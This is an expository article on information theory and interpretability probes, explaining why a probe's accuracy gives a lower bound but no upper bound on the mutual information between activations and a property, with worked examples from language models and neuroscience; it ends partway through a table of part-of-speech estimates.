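# Whether probe accuracy can bound the information in a neural network's activations

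## Probes, mutual information and the data processing inequality

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to test, for example, whether a language model's internal state separates true statements from false ones, or whether it represents a carried digit halfway through a sum. A probe's score is usually the percentage of its predictions that are correct. Researchers can use information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a mathematics of communication, to work out what that score proves about the amount of information the internal state contains about the property. A high score shows that the state contains at least a certain amount, but a low score sets no upper limit unless someone can show that no better probe exists, which can't be shown from data alone.

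### Activations and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token position from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones, so the new vector can reflect context. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with components for both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and they are identified by layer and token position. OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from every stage of its training, has 64 layers,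 each of which produces 5,120 numbers at every position.

Write X for the input, Y for the property of interest, A for the activations at a stated layer and position, and Ŷ for the probe's prediction of Y. To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs with known labels, stores the activations beside the labels, and fits a classifier to the pairs. The network itself stays fixed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the standard linear probe as

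Ŷ = g(WA + b)

where W holds a row of weights for each possible label, b holds a constant for each label, and g turns the resulting totals into probabilities. Fitting means adjusting W and b until the predictions on the labelled examples go wrong as little as possible. A probe of this kind can only weigh the activations and add them up; a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer between A and Ŷ and can pick up more complicated patterns. The researcher then scores the probe on examples kept out of the fitting and compares the result with a baseline, such as always naming the commonest label. All this is cheap enough to repeat on a large scale. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, fitted 7,744 probes to two versions of one model that was doing addition, with a separate probe for each layer, type of token position, column of the sum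 and quantity to predict.

An experiment in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because the experimenters controlled exactly where the information came from. They gave OLMo 3 32B a prompt with nine short numbered sentences and, while the model processed them, added a vector to the activations of every token in one sentence. The prompt ended by asking for the number of the altered sentence. Let Y be that number, from one to nine. The prompt's wording did not depend on which sentence they altered, so the text contained no information about Y. The probe was a linear classifier on the activations of layer 24 at the last token of the prompt, with 288 labelled trials in each round of fitting.

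At an early checkpoint, after 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe identified the right sentence in 98.3% of held-out trials. The model's own answer at that checkpoint was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing among nine options. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model's answer 89.6%. Rubin and colleagues chose the place and strength of the injection from a wider range of settings, but they based the choice on the finished model's answers rather than the probe's, and the probe's accuracy is far above chance in any case.

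### Uncertainty in bits

A figure like 98.3% belongs to one particular probe together with the activations it works on. To speak of what the activations carry regardless of who does the reading, one needs a quantity with no probe in its definition. Mutual information is that quantity, and it starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain Y is before anyone has looked at anything else:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y))

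The sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of a bit as one yes-or-no question. For a fair coin, the answer to "Did it come up heads?" tells you the outcome. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. For nine equally likely sentences, the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

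Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows A. Mutual information is the difference that knowing A has made:

H(Y|A) = Σ p(y,a) log₂ (1/p(y|a))

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Timme and Lapish illustrate these with a pair of linked coins. Each coin is fair, but the two tend to agree. Both land heads 40% of the time, both land tails 40% of the time, and each of the two mismatches happens 10% of the time. If the first coin is Y and the second is A, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit before seeing A. Y matches A with probability 0.8, so the uncertainty remaining after seeing A is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), which is 0.722 bits (the tutorial prints 0.73). The mutual information is the difference, about 0.278 bits. Seeing A removes just over a quarter of the uncertainty about Y, even though the coins match 80% of the time.

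Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when Y and A are statistically independent. It is therefore positive for any kind of dependence, whereas a correlation coefficient can be zero for two variables with a nonlinear relationship. Mutual information also counts a dependence in full even if no practical algorithm could exploit it.

However, researchers can seldom compute I(Y;A), because the formula requires the joint distribution of Y and A. The obvious way to estimate that distribution is to count how often each combination of values occurs, and Timme and Lapish report an informal rule of more than ten observations per combination. An activation vector in OLMo 3 32B has 5,120 entries, so even recording only whether each entry is high or low would leave 2 to the power of 5,120 patterns to count. Researchers therefore use decoders, such as probes, and try to learn something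 about I(Y;A) from how well the decoders perform.

### The data processing inequality

What connects the two is a theorem about computation. A probe takes A and produces Ŷ, and no such step can add information about Y:

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;A)

This is the data processing inequality. The proof, as Chodrow (2019) gives it in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, uses one more quantity: the conditional mutual information I(Y;Ŷ|A), which is the information that Ŷ supplies about Y, on average, to someone who already has A. It too is never negative. The chain rule for mutual information states that learning two things brings the information in one of them plus whatever the other then adds. The order makes no difference, so the information in A and Ŷ together splits in two ways:

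I(Y; A,Ŷ) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;Ŷ|A)

I(Y; A,Ŷ) = I(Y;Ŷ) + I(Y;A|Ŷ)

Since the probe computes Ŷ from A, a person who has A learns nothing further about Y from Ŷ, and I(Y;Ŷ|A) is zero. Setting the two lines equal leaves

I(Y;A) = I(Y;Ŷ) + I(Y;A|Ŷ)

and because the last term cannot be negative, the inequality follows. That last term is also the exact size of the loss, namely what the activations could still add for somebody who had only the probe's prediction.

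Suppose a third coin, Ŷ, copies the second coin but is wrong one time in ten. It then matches the first coin with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and I(Y;Ŷ) is 0.173 bits. The copying errors lose 0.105 of the original 0.278 bits, and no later processing of Ŷ alone can recover them.

The same argument applies to each step in a longer chain. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it from the label through the input and the internal state to the model's output. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) applies it across successive layers, so a layer can carry no more information about Y than the layer before it. For a language model, this holds for all the token positions of a layer together. A single position can gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from other positions. In their experiment, Rubin and colleagues made the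 injection only at the tokens of one sentence, and the last token of the prompt had no trace of it until later layers carried information there.

The proof requires I(Y;Ŷ|A) = 0, which means that the prediction Ŷ can depend on Y only through A. Ŷ need not be a fixed function of A. As Chodrow notes, it is enough that Ŷ and Y are independent given A, so a probe can break ties at random. The condition fails if the probe has a second source of evidence about Y. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define the readout as taking only the representation as input. Otherwise, an outside observation could supply information missing from the representation, and the score would no longer measure what the representation contains.

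Fitting can also break the chain. The training labels shape W and b, so predictions on the training examples depend on Y through a route that bypasses A. This is a serious problem when activations outnumber examples. With 5,120 activations and 288 trials, a linear classifier can in general reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Scoring on held-out examples restores the chain, because once W and b are fixed, the prediction for a new example depends only on its activations. Rubin and colleagues also kept all trials from the same passage on the same side of the split.

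Test labels can still leak in through later choices. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) left out one of their earlier plots because the best layer had been selected by its accuracy on the test set.

The data processing inequality still holds when a probe succeeds through a correlated feature. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe for part of speech may really be detecting word frequency, which is correlated with it. That is a good reason to be careful about what a network represents. But if word frequency is in the activations and helps to predict part of speech, then the activations carry information about part of speech in Shannon's sense.

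### The best possible decoder, and why failure sets no ceiling

For any A and Y, no decoder is more accurate than the Bayes-optimal decoder, which takes activations a and picks the value of Y with the highest probability p(y|a) under the true distribution. For each a, a decoder that answers y is right with probability p(y|a), so no answer can do better than the most probable one. The optimal decoder's accuracy is the average of that highest probability over A. With the linked coins, the optimal decoder guesses that Y matches A and is right 80% of the time. *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code* gives a counterpart to the data processing inequality for accuracy: processing the data first cannot raise the optimal decoder's accuracy either.

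The information in A thus limits how much any decoder can extract, which is how *Reading spike timing without a clock*, a study of nerve signals, introduces mutual information. A decoder's performance therefore gives a lower bound on the information in A, and *Estimating information in time-varying signals* uses decoders to obtain such bounds when the information is too hard to compute exactly. The probe of Rubin and colleagues identifies the sentence correctly 98.3% of the time, so the activations at that layer and position must carry a good part of the 3.17 bits, though converting the percentage into bits takes a further calculation.

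Probe accuracy gives no comparable upper bound. A probe that ignores A and always answers "heads" scores 50% on a fair coin Y whether A is independent of Y or a perfect copy of it, so its score is compatible with every value of I(Y;A) from 0 to 1 bit. The introspection experiment provides a real example. The model's own answer is also a decoder of its layer-24 activations, and at the early checkpoint it performed at chance. A linear classifier could find the altered sentence from those activations almost every time, so treating the model's score as an upper bound would have led to the false conclusion that they held no information about the sentence.

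Ravulapalli and Chadha give an even simpler example. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the model's final state equal Y, and let the model compute two answer scores from that state, 0 for the first answer and Y − 2 for the second. The second score is always lower, so the model always gives the first answer. That answer carries no information about Y, even though the second score determines Y exactly.

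Ravulapalli and Chadha also ran the comparison on a real model, Pythia-1.4B, fitting one decoder to its final state and another to the scores it gave to 25 candidate answers. The model computes the scores from the state, so the state must carry at least as much information about the right answer. Yet at an early checkpoint, the score decoder had a much lower prediction loss than the state decoder on the 232 test trials that the model got wrong. Since the scores can't contain more information than the state, the likelier causes are the ones they name, which are limited decoders, only 20 training examples per class, and test prompts with different wording. The state decoder's higher loss is therefore weak evidence about how much information the state contains.

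Most low scores come with no such clue. At the last token of the prompt, Dalton's probes correctly predicted whether a column of the sum had received a carry in 71% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 57%. Their accuracy for the digit of the result was about 23%, below the 25% from always guessing the most common digit. Yet the two versions of the model answered 84% and 93% of the sums correctly when they reasoned step by step and finished. Perhaps the model had not computed the digit by the end of the prompt, or perhaps the digit was there in a form that no linear probe can read. The probes also had at most 192 training problems, which is few for a ten-way classification. Dalton claims only that a single linear probe does not reliably recover the digit, and the score does not support a stronger claim.

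Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, draw a stronger conclusion from better evidence. They trained small models on three-digit addition, with the digits in reverse order, and probed the activations at the equals sign. In models that write the result digit by digit, the probes could decode only the units digit, and accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer. In models that produce the whole number as one token, all three digits were decodable by the last layer. Nonlinear probes gave broadly the same results. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the digit-by-digit models have not yet resolved the tens and hundreds, which is reasonable because the same kind of probe works on the other models. The results would not show that the activations lack mutual information with those digits. If the activations at the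 equals sign hold traces of the two numbers being added, they carry information about every digit of the sum, whether or not the network has done the addition.

A low probe score would give an upper bound on the information about y in the activations if the probe were known to be Bayes-optimal. Confirming that it is Bayes-optimal requires knowing the true p(y|a), which would make the probe unnecessary. Held-out data can show that one probe performs better than another, but they cannot rule out a better, untried probe. Barez and colleagues therefore count it as an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded.

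### Encoding and decoding

Neuroscientists faced this question before machine-learning researchers did. Because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to the next, they asked how much a response reveals about the stimulus. They call the conversion of stimuli into responses encoding, and the information encoded is the mutual information between the two. Decoding is the reverse task of estimating the stimulus from the response, which machine-learning researchers call classification. Keller and Eisenmann regard linear probing as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established technique for decoding brain scans. The main difference is recording quality. Each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a researcher can read every activation in a language model exactly.

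The theorem applies unchanged when Y is the stimulus and A is the neural response. Su and Zhang define encoding and decodability similarly for artificial networks. Encoding depends only on the representation and the variable, while decodability also depends on which family of readouts one allows and how much error one tolerates.

Some of the neuroscientists' measures seemed to show a decoder extracting more information than the responses encoded. The data processing inequality always rules this out, so the problem had to be in what the two numbers measured.

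## From a probe's score to a number of bits

Comparing a decoder with the activations it works on requires a common unit, and a probe's score is usually a percentage. A short calculation converts the percentage into a minimum number of bits for any probe, however crude, but it can be converted into a maximum only if the probe is Bayes-optimal.

### Lower bounds that hold for any probe

The standard conversion is Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain in two steps. Suppose Y has K possible labels and the probe is wrong a fraction e of the time. Someone who has the prediction Ŷ and wants to know Y can first ask whether the prediction is right. The answer to that yes-or-no question has an entropy of

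H₂(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))

If the prediction is right, nothing remains to find out. If it is wrong, at most K − 1 labels are left, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. So H(Y|Ŷ) is at most H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1). Subtracting this from H(Y) and applying the data processing inequality gives

I(Y;A) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ) ≥ H(Y) − H₂(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

If two labels are equally common and a probe is right 90% of the time, the last term is zero and H₂(0.1) is 0.469, so the activations carry at least 0.531 bits about the label. For the probe that found the altered sentence among nine in 98.3% of trials, the lower bound is 2.99 bits out of a possible 3.17. Many applications use a simplified form of the inequality, (1 − e) log₂ K − 1, which would give only 2.12 bits for that probe. Scarlett and Cevher point out that the simplified form is useless for two labels because it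 is never above zero.

The bound depends on H(Y), so an accuracy figure is of little use without the label proportions. If 90% of the labels are the same, H(Y) is 0.469 bits, and a probe accuracy of 90% gives a lower bound of zero. This is correct, since a probe that ignores the activations can do equally well. If the 57% baseline is the share of the more common answer, the 71% to 74% accuracy of Dalton's carry probes implies at least 0.12 to 0.16 bits out of 0.99.

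Fano's inequality uses only the number of errors. A confusion matrix, the table of how often each true label receives each prediction, also records which errors the probe makes, and the mutual information between label and prediction follows directly from it:

I(Y;Ŷ) = Σ p(y,ŷ) log₂ [ p(y,ŷ) / (p(y) p(ŷ)) ]

Neuroscientists often compute mutual information from the confusion matrix, because the matrix has only K × K cells however many neurons they record. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents* notes that this quantity reflects the distribution of decoding errors, which the fraction correct does not. For example, suppose a probe is right 70% of the time on four equally likely labels. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong labels, the confusion matrix gives 0.64 bits, the same as Fano's inequality. If it confuses each label with only one partner, the matrix gives 1.12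 bits. A probe that always named the next label on the list would have 0% accuracy but still convey all 2 bits.

*Estimating information in time-varying signals* warns that the more accurate of two decoders can give less information. Suppose that one input in ten has some rare property, and that A is a single unit that comes on for 80% of the inputs with the property and 10% of those without it. Even when the unit is on, the property is present only 47% of the time, so the Bayes-optimal decoder always answers "absent". It is right 90% of the time, but its answers contain no information about the property. A decoder that answers "present" whenever the unit is on is right 89% of the time, and its confusion matrix gives 0.163 bits, which here is all the information A contains about the property.

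Most probes output probabilities as well as an answer, and these lead to a third lower bound. Let q(y|a) be the probability that the probe assigns to label y when the activations are a. Its cross-entropy loss L is the average of log₂(1/q(y|a)) over true pairs of label and activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the loss into two parts:

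L = H(Y|A) + average of log₂ [ p(y|a) / q(y|a) ]

The second part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it is the price of using the wrong probabilities, the same cost that a mismatched decoder pays. It follows that

I(Y;A) ≥ H(Y) − L

with L in bits (software usually reports it in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it).

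This bound can be much higher or much lower than the one from accuracy. In the balanced case at 90% accuracy, a probe that always assigns 90% to its answer has a loss of 0.469 bits, which again gives a bound of 0.531 bits. If it always assigns 99% but is still right only 90% of the time, the bound drops to 0.32 bits. At 99.99% the bound is below zero, although the answers have not changed. The bound is higher if the probe is less confident on the inputs it is more likely to get wrong. For example, a probe that assigns 100% to the correct label on 80% of inputs and 50% to each label on the rest is also 90% accurate, but its loss is 0.2 bits and the bound is 0.8 bits.

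Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the best probe for estimating mutual information is the one with the lowest loss, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. This went against the custom of keeping probes simple. They also compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with a control that gives each word one fixed vector. The BERT vector identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the control does. But the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the difference in information, and it can be negative. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages they tested, but the other six results are not evidence that BERT's vectors hold less information.

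### An upper bound for the best possible decoder

To get a bound in the other direction, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, tightened an earlier result of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi by a factor of two. Take two labels, and let p be the true probability of the first label given some particular activations. The Bayes-optimal decoder picks the likelier label, so it errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). The uncertainty that remains is H₂(p). Plotted against p, H₂(p) is an arch that rises from 0 to 1 bit at p = ½ and falls back to 0. Twice the error is a tent with straight sides through the same three points, so it lies on or below the arch everywhere. Averaging over the activations gives H(Y|A) ≥ 2e*, where e* is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal decoder, and therefore

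I(Y;A) ≤ H(Y) − 2e*

The same inequality holds for any number of labels, which Hellman and Raviv prove by merging two labels at a time. (They use the letter I for the conditional entropy, which can confuse a modern reader.)

An ordinary probe's error e is at least as large as e*, so using e in the formula gives a number that is either correct or too low. If the probe's quality is unknown, the only remaining upper bound is H(Y).

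With balanced labels and 90% accuracy, then, the activations carry at least 0.531 bits. They carry at most 0.8 bits if the probe is Bayes-optimal and at most 1 bit if it may not be. Each of the three figures is the exact answer in some case:

| What the activations hold | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of the best decoder | I(Y;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 90% | 0.531 bits |
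| A correct copy of Y 80% of the time, a blank otherwise | 90% | 90% | 0.8 bits |
| A perfect copy of Y, in a form that the probe misreads 10% of the time | 90% | 100% | 1 bit |

Engineers call the first case symmetric noise and the second erasure. In the erasure case, the decoder is right on the 80% of inputs where it receives the label and on half of the 20% where it guesses. If its guesses and the third probe's errors are each split evenly between the two labels, all three rows produce the same confusion matrix, so no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish them. The first row lies on Fano's bound, and *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) shows that for two labels, every point on that bound corresponds to some possible case.

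With more than two labels, the optimal decoder's confusion matrix can tighten the upper bound. In an example from Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik's *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (2018), applied to five equally likely labels, four of the decoder's answers are always right. The fifth, which it gives 60% of the time, is right only a third of the time. The overall error is 40%, so Hellman and Raviv's formula caps the information at 1.52 bits out of 2.32. But when an optimal decoder's answer is right only a third of the time, at least three labels remain possible, leaving at least log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty. This lowers the cap to 1.37 bits. The tighter bound still depends on having the optimal decoder, the only case Hledík and colleagues claim it for.

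A similar formula bounds the probe's estimate of the information rather than the information itself. *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) shows that the estimate H(Y) − L cannot exceed H(Y) − e bits. Whenever a probe predicts the wrong label, it has given the true one a probability of at most ½, so its loss on that example is at least 1 bit. The average loss L is therefore at least the error rate e. With two balanced labels and 90% accuracy, the estimate is at most 0.9 bits, though the activations may hold the full bit.

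Choi and colleagues also measured how far off such estimates can be. They probed the 24 layers of XLS-R, a speech model, to identify which of 76 words a clip contained. The linear probes' estimate was highest in the middle layers, as if the network had gained information along the way. Fine-tuning all the later layers as one large probe gave higher estimates, so the early layers held information about the word that the linear probes had missed. Some of the rise toward the middle layers could still be real, because the linear probes used an average over the length of the clip, and one layer's average is not a function of the previous layer's average.

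### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function shows how far a limited probe can fall short. Let A be two on/off units, with all four combinations equally likely, and let Y be 1 when exactly one unit is on. The activations determine Y, so I(Y;A) is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b and answers 1 if the score is positive. The scores for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as those for (0,1) and (1,0). The first two scores therefore cannot both be negative while the other two are both positive, so the probe must get at least one combination wrong. It can get the other three right by answering 1 whenever at least one unit is on, so the best accuracy a linear probe can reach is 75%.

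By Fano's inequality, 75% accuracy on balanced labels implies at least 1 − H₂(0.25) = 0.189 bits of information about the label. The confusion matrix gives a higher figure, because all the errors occur when the probe predicts 1. The probe predicts 0 a quarter of the time and is always right when it does, while its predictions of 1 are right in two cases out of three. This leaves ¾ × H₂(1/3) = 0.689 bits of uncertainty, so I(Y;Ŷ) is 0.311 bits. Treating this probe as the optimal decoder and applying Hellman and Raviv's formula would give an upper bound of 0.5 bits on the information in the activations, which actually carry 1 bit.

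Researchers usually fit linear probes by minimizing cross-entropy loss rather than by counting errors. On these four points, the best fit sets both weights to zero and assigns 50% to every case, so its loss is 1 bit and the resulting lower bound is 0. The two pairs again have equal total scores, and because the loss curves upward, any nonzero weights that lower the loss on some points raise it by at least as much on the others. Supplying the product a₁a₂ as a third input would make a linear probe perfect.

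The same thing happens with less artificial data. In *Estimating information in time-varying signals*, the researchers simulated a molecule whose count had the same average under two chemical inputs but fluctuated twice as fast under one of them. Because they knew the simulation's equations, they could calculate the true probabilities, and long recordings carried more than 90% of the possible 1 bit. A linear classifier extracted essentially none of it. A small neural network and a nonlinear classifier did better, but with 10,000 recordings per input, both still extracted less than a decoder the researchers had built around averages and correlations, the right features for this problem. Someone without the equations could not have known how much information the classifiers had missed.

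### Why samples cannot supply the upper bound

Trying stronger probes until the score stops improving can make an upper bound plausible, but it can't prove one, because a sample of activations and labels is compatible with very different amounts of information.

Suppose a researcher has collected n examples in which no activation vector occurs twice and the labels look like coin flips. The labels may be coin flips independent of A, in which case I(Y;A) is 0. Or a fixed rule may assign a label to every possible activation vector, with each label chosen in advance by a coin flip. Then A determines Y, and I(Y;A) is 1 bit (or very nearly, since the rule may not split the vectors exactly in half). As long as no vector repeats, each example's label comes from a separate coin flip, so the samples have exactly the same distribution under both explanations.

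Suppose a procedure computes an upper bound from samples and is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the true distribution. Under the fixed rule, it must report about 1 bit at least 95% of the time. It receives the same samples when the labels are real coin flips, so it must report about 1 bit just as often, although the true value is 0. A procedure this reliable for every distribution can do no better than H(Y) in this case. More data does not help while the vectors remain distinct.

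*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a closely related theorem about the label probabilities p(y|a), which an upper bound on information would have to constrain. If a method's intervals for these probabilities are reliable for every distribution, they must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, just as often. When every label is a coin flip, the intervals must therefore often stretch from ½ to 0 or 1, however large the sample is. The proof compares drawing n activation vectors with and without replacement from a list of M vectors with fixed labels. The two procedures differ only if some vector is drawn twice, which has a probability of at most n²/M, and M can be as large as one likes.

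The n² roughly indicates when the argument applies. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), with M equally likely vectors, the intervals stay wide when M is much larger than n² and can become narrow when M is much smaller. Forty on/off units already have about a trillion patterns, and if these were about equally common, a set of 10,000 examples would almost never contain a repeat. A language model's layer has far more possible patterns, since it has thousands of units with finely graded values. If the same vectors often appeared with both label 0 and label 1, this would put an upper limit on the information, because no decoder could be right both times.

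It is reasonable to expect that a network doesn't store a property by an arbitrary rule with a separate entry for every vector. A researcher who assumes that p(y|a) varies smoothly, or belongs to some known family, can derive an upper bound on the information from data. But the bound is guaranteed only if the assumption is true, and the researcher can't test the assumption by seeing a probe fail, because the probe would also fail if the rule were arbitrary.

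The number of samples also limits the lower bound, though this seldom matters for probes. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that a lower bound guaranteed to hold for every distribution can hardly ever exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats when it is computed from N samples (a nat is 1.44 bits). About N² equally likely values are again enough to make repeats rare, so N samples cannot distinguish a distribution with a small multiple of N² values from one with vastly more. For 1,000 examples the limit is about 27 bits. This is a serious obstacle to measuring the information between whole inputs and whole layers, which may run to hundreds of bits. A label with nine values has at most 3.17 bits, so the limit never affects it.

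### What the lower bound needs in practice

The inequalities use a probe's true error rate or loss, which a researcher can only estimate from held-out examples. These estimates are unbiased but noisy. If a probe gets 90 of 100 test examples right, the normal approximation puts its true accuracy above about 85% with 95% confidence, which lowers the bound on information from 0.531 to about 0.39 bits. With 900 right out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.48 bits. A loss-based bound needs more care because one confident mistake can add many bits to the total loss. The researcher has to keep the probe's probabilities away from zero to get a reliable margin of error.

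Chance patterns in a small confusion matrix also look like information. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *MINT*, a software toolbox for neuroscience, warn that this bias can be as large as the true value when researchers estimate information directly from counts. With eight labels and 100 test trials, a decoder that guesses at random will appear to convey about a third of a bit. *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals with passive familiarization* used eight sounds and corrected for the bias by shuffling. The researchers randomly reassigned the responses to sounds five times, calculated the information each time, and subtracted the average from the real figure. This correction reduces the bias but does not produce a guaranteed minimum, which can be obtained by converting a confidence limit on the accuracy with Fano's inequality.

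Choosing the best of many probes inflates the score. Suppose a network's activations contain no information about a balanced binary property, and a researcher trains one probe on each of 64 layers and tests each probe on 100 examples. A typical probe will score about 50%, but if the probes' errors are independent, the best of the 64 will score about 62%. Real layers resemble each other, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Almost 400 of Dalton's 7,744 probes would pass a 5% significance test even if none were truly better than chance. To correct for this, the researcher can choose the layer and probe on one set of examples and report the score on another, or can use a stricter confidence level in proportion to the number of probes.

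Label leakage makes the bound wrong when the test set contains near-copies of training examples, because the probe can use memorized answers and its score then overstates how well it would do on new inputs. If the label leaks because the prompt contains the answer, the activations may well carry information about Y, and the lower bound is correct, though perhaps of little interest.

Finally, I(Y;A) depends on the distribution of inputs, so the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test set. Even a change in the label proportions alters it. Suppose a probe errs on 10% of inputs with a property and 10% of those without it. On a balanced test set, its answers convey 0.531 bits. If only one input in a hundred has the property, they convey 0.025 bits out of a possible 0.081, although the probe and the distribution of activations for each label are the same.

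### An upper bound from assumptions about noise

Neuroscientists have a strong reason to want upper bounds, because they record only some of an animal's neurons and would like to know how precisely the whole population could represent a stimulus. Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, estimate this limit from two decoders. They divide the recorded neurons into two halves and decode the same stimulus from each half. Each decoder's error is the sum of a part common to all the neurons and a part private to its half:

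error₁ = δ + φ₁, error₂ = δ + φ₂

Recording more neurons would average out the private errors φ₁ and φ₂, but not the shared error δ. If the decoders are unbiased and δ, φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, the covariance of the two decoders' errors equals the variance of δ, which is the lowest error variance that a population of any size can reach.

Le and Wei applied a version of the method to recordings of up to 800 neurons in monkeys that were looking left or right. Their measure of how well the two directions could be told apart was d-prime, the distance between the average responses in units of the noise's standard deviation. Ordinary decoding gave a d-prime of about 6.8. The inferred limits for the four sessions ranged from 10.2 to 13.5, well below the values that an earlier team had extrapolated from the same data. The difference between 6.8 and the inferred limits is very small in bits, because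 a choice between two directions carries at most 1 bit. If the noise is Gaussian, a d-prime of 6.8 means fewer than one error in a thousand, which gives more than 0.99 bits.

Le and Wei's results for the mouse visual cortex show how much such limits depend on the method. Two earlier studies, which used about 1,000 neurons or fewer, estimated that the irreducible error in decoding the angle of a striped pattern was above 5 degrees. With more than 10,000 neurons, Le and Wei estimated it at about 0.8 degrees, and at about 0.26 degrees in a second experiment with closely spaced angles. When they applied standard decoding to about as few neurons as the earlier studies had used, the estimate rose to about 4 degrees, so much of the apparent limit had come from the small number of neurons and the decoding method. In simulations with few trials and two stimuli, their own method also set the limit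 on d-prime too low, which makes that limit invalid as an upper bound. The editors of *eLife*, which published the work as a reviewed preprint, call the evidence for its robustness "currently incomplete".

The method also needs responses that vary when the same stimulus is repeated. A language model computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding differences, so there is no trial-to-trial noise to measure.

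## How much information a deterministic network's activations carry

A language model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text, so researchers can often work out how much information the activations carry before they train a probe. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations carry exactly as much information about any property as the input does:

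I(Y;A) = I(Y;X)

If a deterministic network produces different activations for every prompt, the activations carry as much information about a label Y as the prompt does, whatever the network has learned. For example, suppose each prompt contains a number that is the product of two large primes, and let Y be the last digit of the smaller prime. The number determines its factors, so the prompt carries all the information about Y, roughly 2 bits. The activations carry the same 2 bits, even if the network cannot factor the number.

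### The argument from unique activations

Pimentel and colleagues proved the equality for BERT by applying the data processing inequality twice. The network computes A from X, so A cannot carry more information about Y than X does. But if no two inputs share the same activations, one could in principle list every possible input beside its activations and use the list to look up X from A. The look-up is also a processing step, so its result cannot carry more information about Y than A does:

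I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;A) ≥ I(Y; X recovered from A) = I(Y;X)

The two ends are the same quantity, so everything between them must equal it too.

The proof assumes that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers. Even if each sentence's vector were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the chance of a repeat would be zero. This shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but not that a network gives each sentence its own, since a network doesn't draw its vectors at random. If all its weights were zero, for example, it would give every sentence the same vector.

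If the assumption also holds for random weights, an untrained network carries as much information about part of speech as a trained one. Training can then change the form of the information but cannot add to the amount. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would show only how far sentences determine the tags of their words, which is a fact about language, not the network. They suggested instead studying how easily a probe can extract the information.

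### Estimates that fell short

They also estimated the information, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. For English part-of-speech tags, the entropy H(Y) was 3.61 bits. The selected probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag when given BERT's vector for a word, and 0.39 bits when given the vector from fastText, the control, which has one fixed vector per word. By the cross-entropy bound, BERT's vectors therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, and fastText's at least 3.22. If the sentence always determines the tag and BERT's vectors are unique, they carry the full 3.61 bits, and the missing 0.23 is due to the probe.

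The estimate for BERT fell below the control's in six languages, by amounts ranging from under 0.01 bits in Telugu to 0.13 bits in Turkish. The inequality rules out such a shortfall for the true values. The table gives three positive and three negative differences.

| Language | Training words | H(Y) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Estimated gain from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
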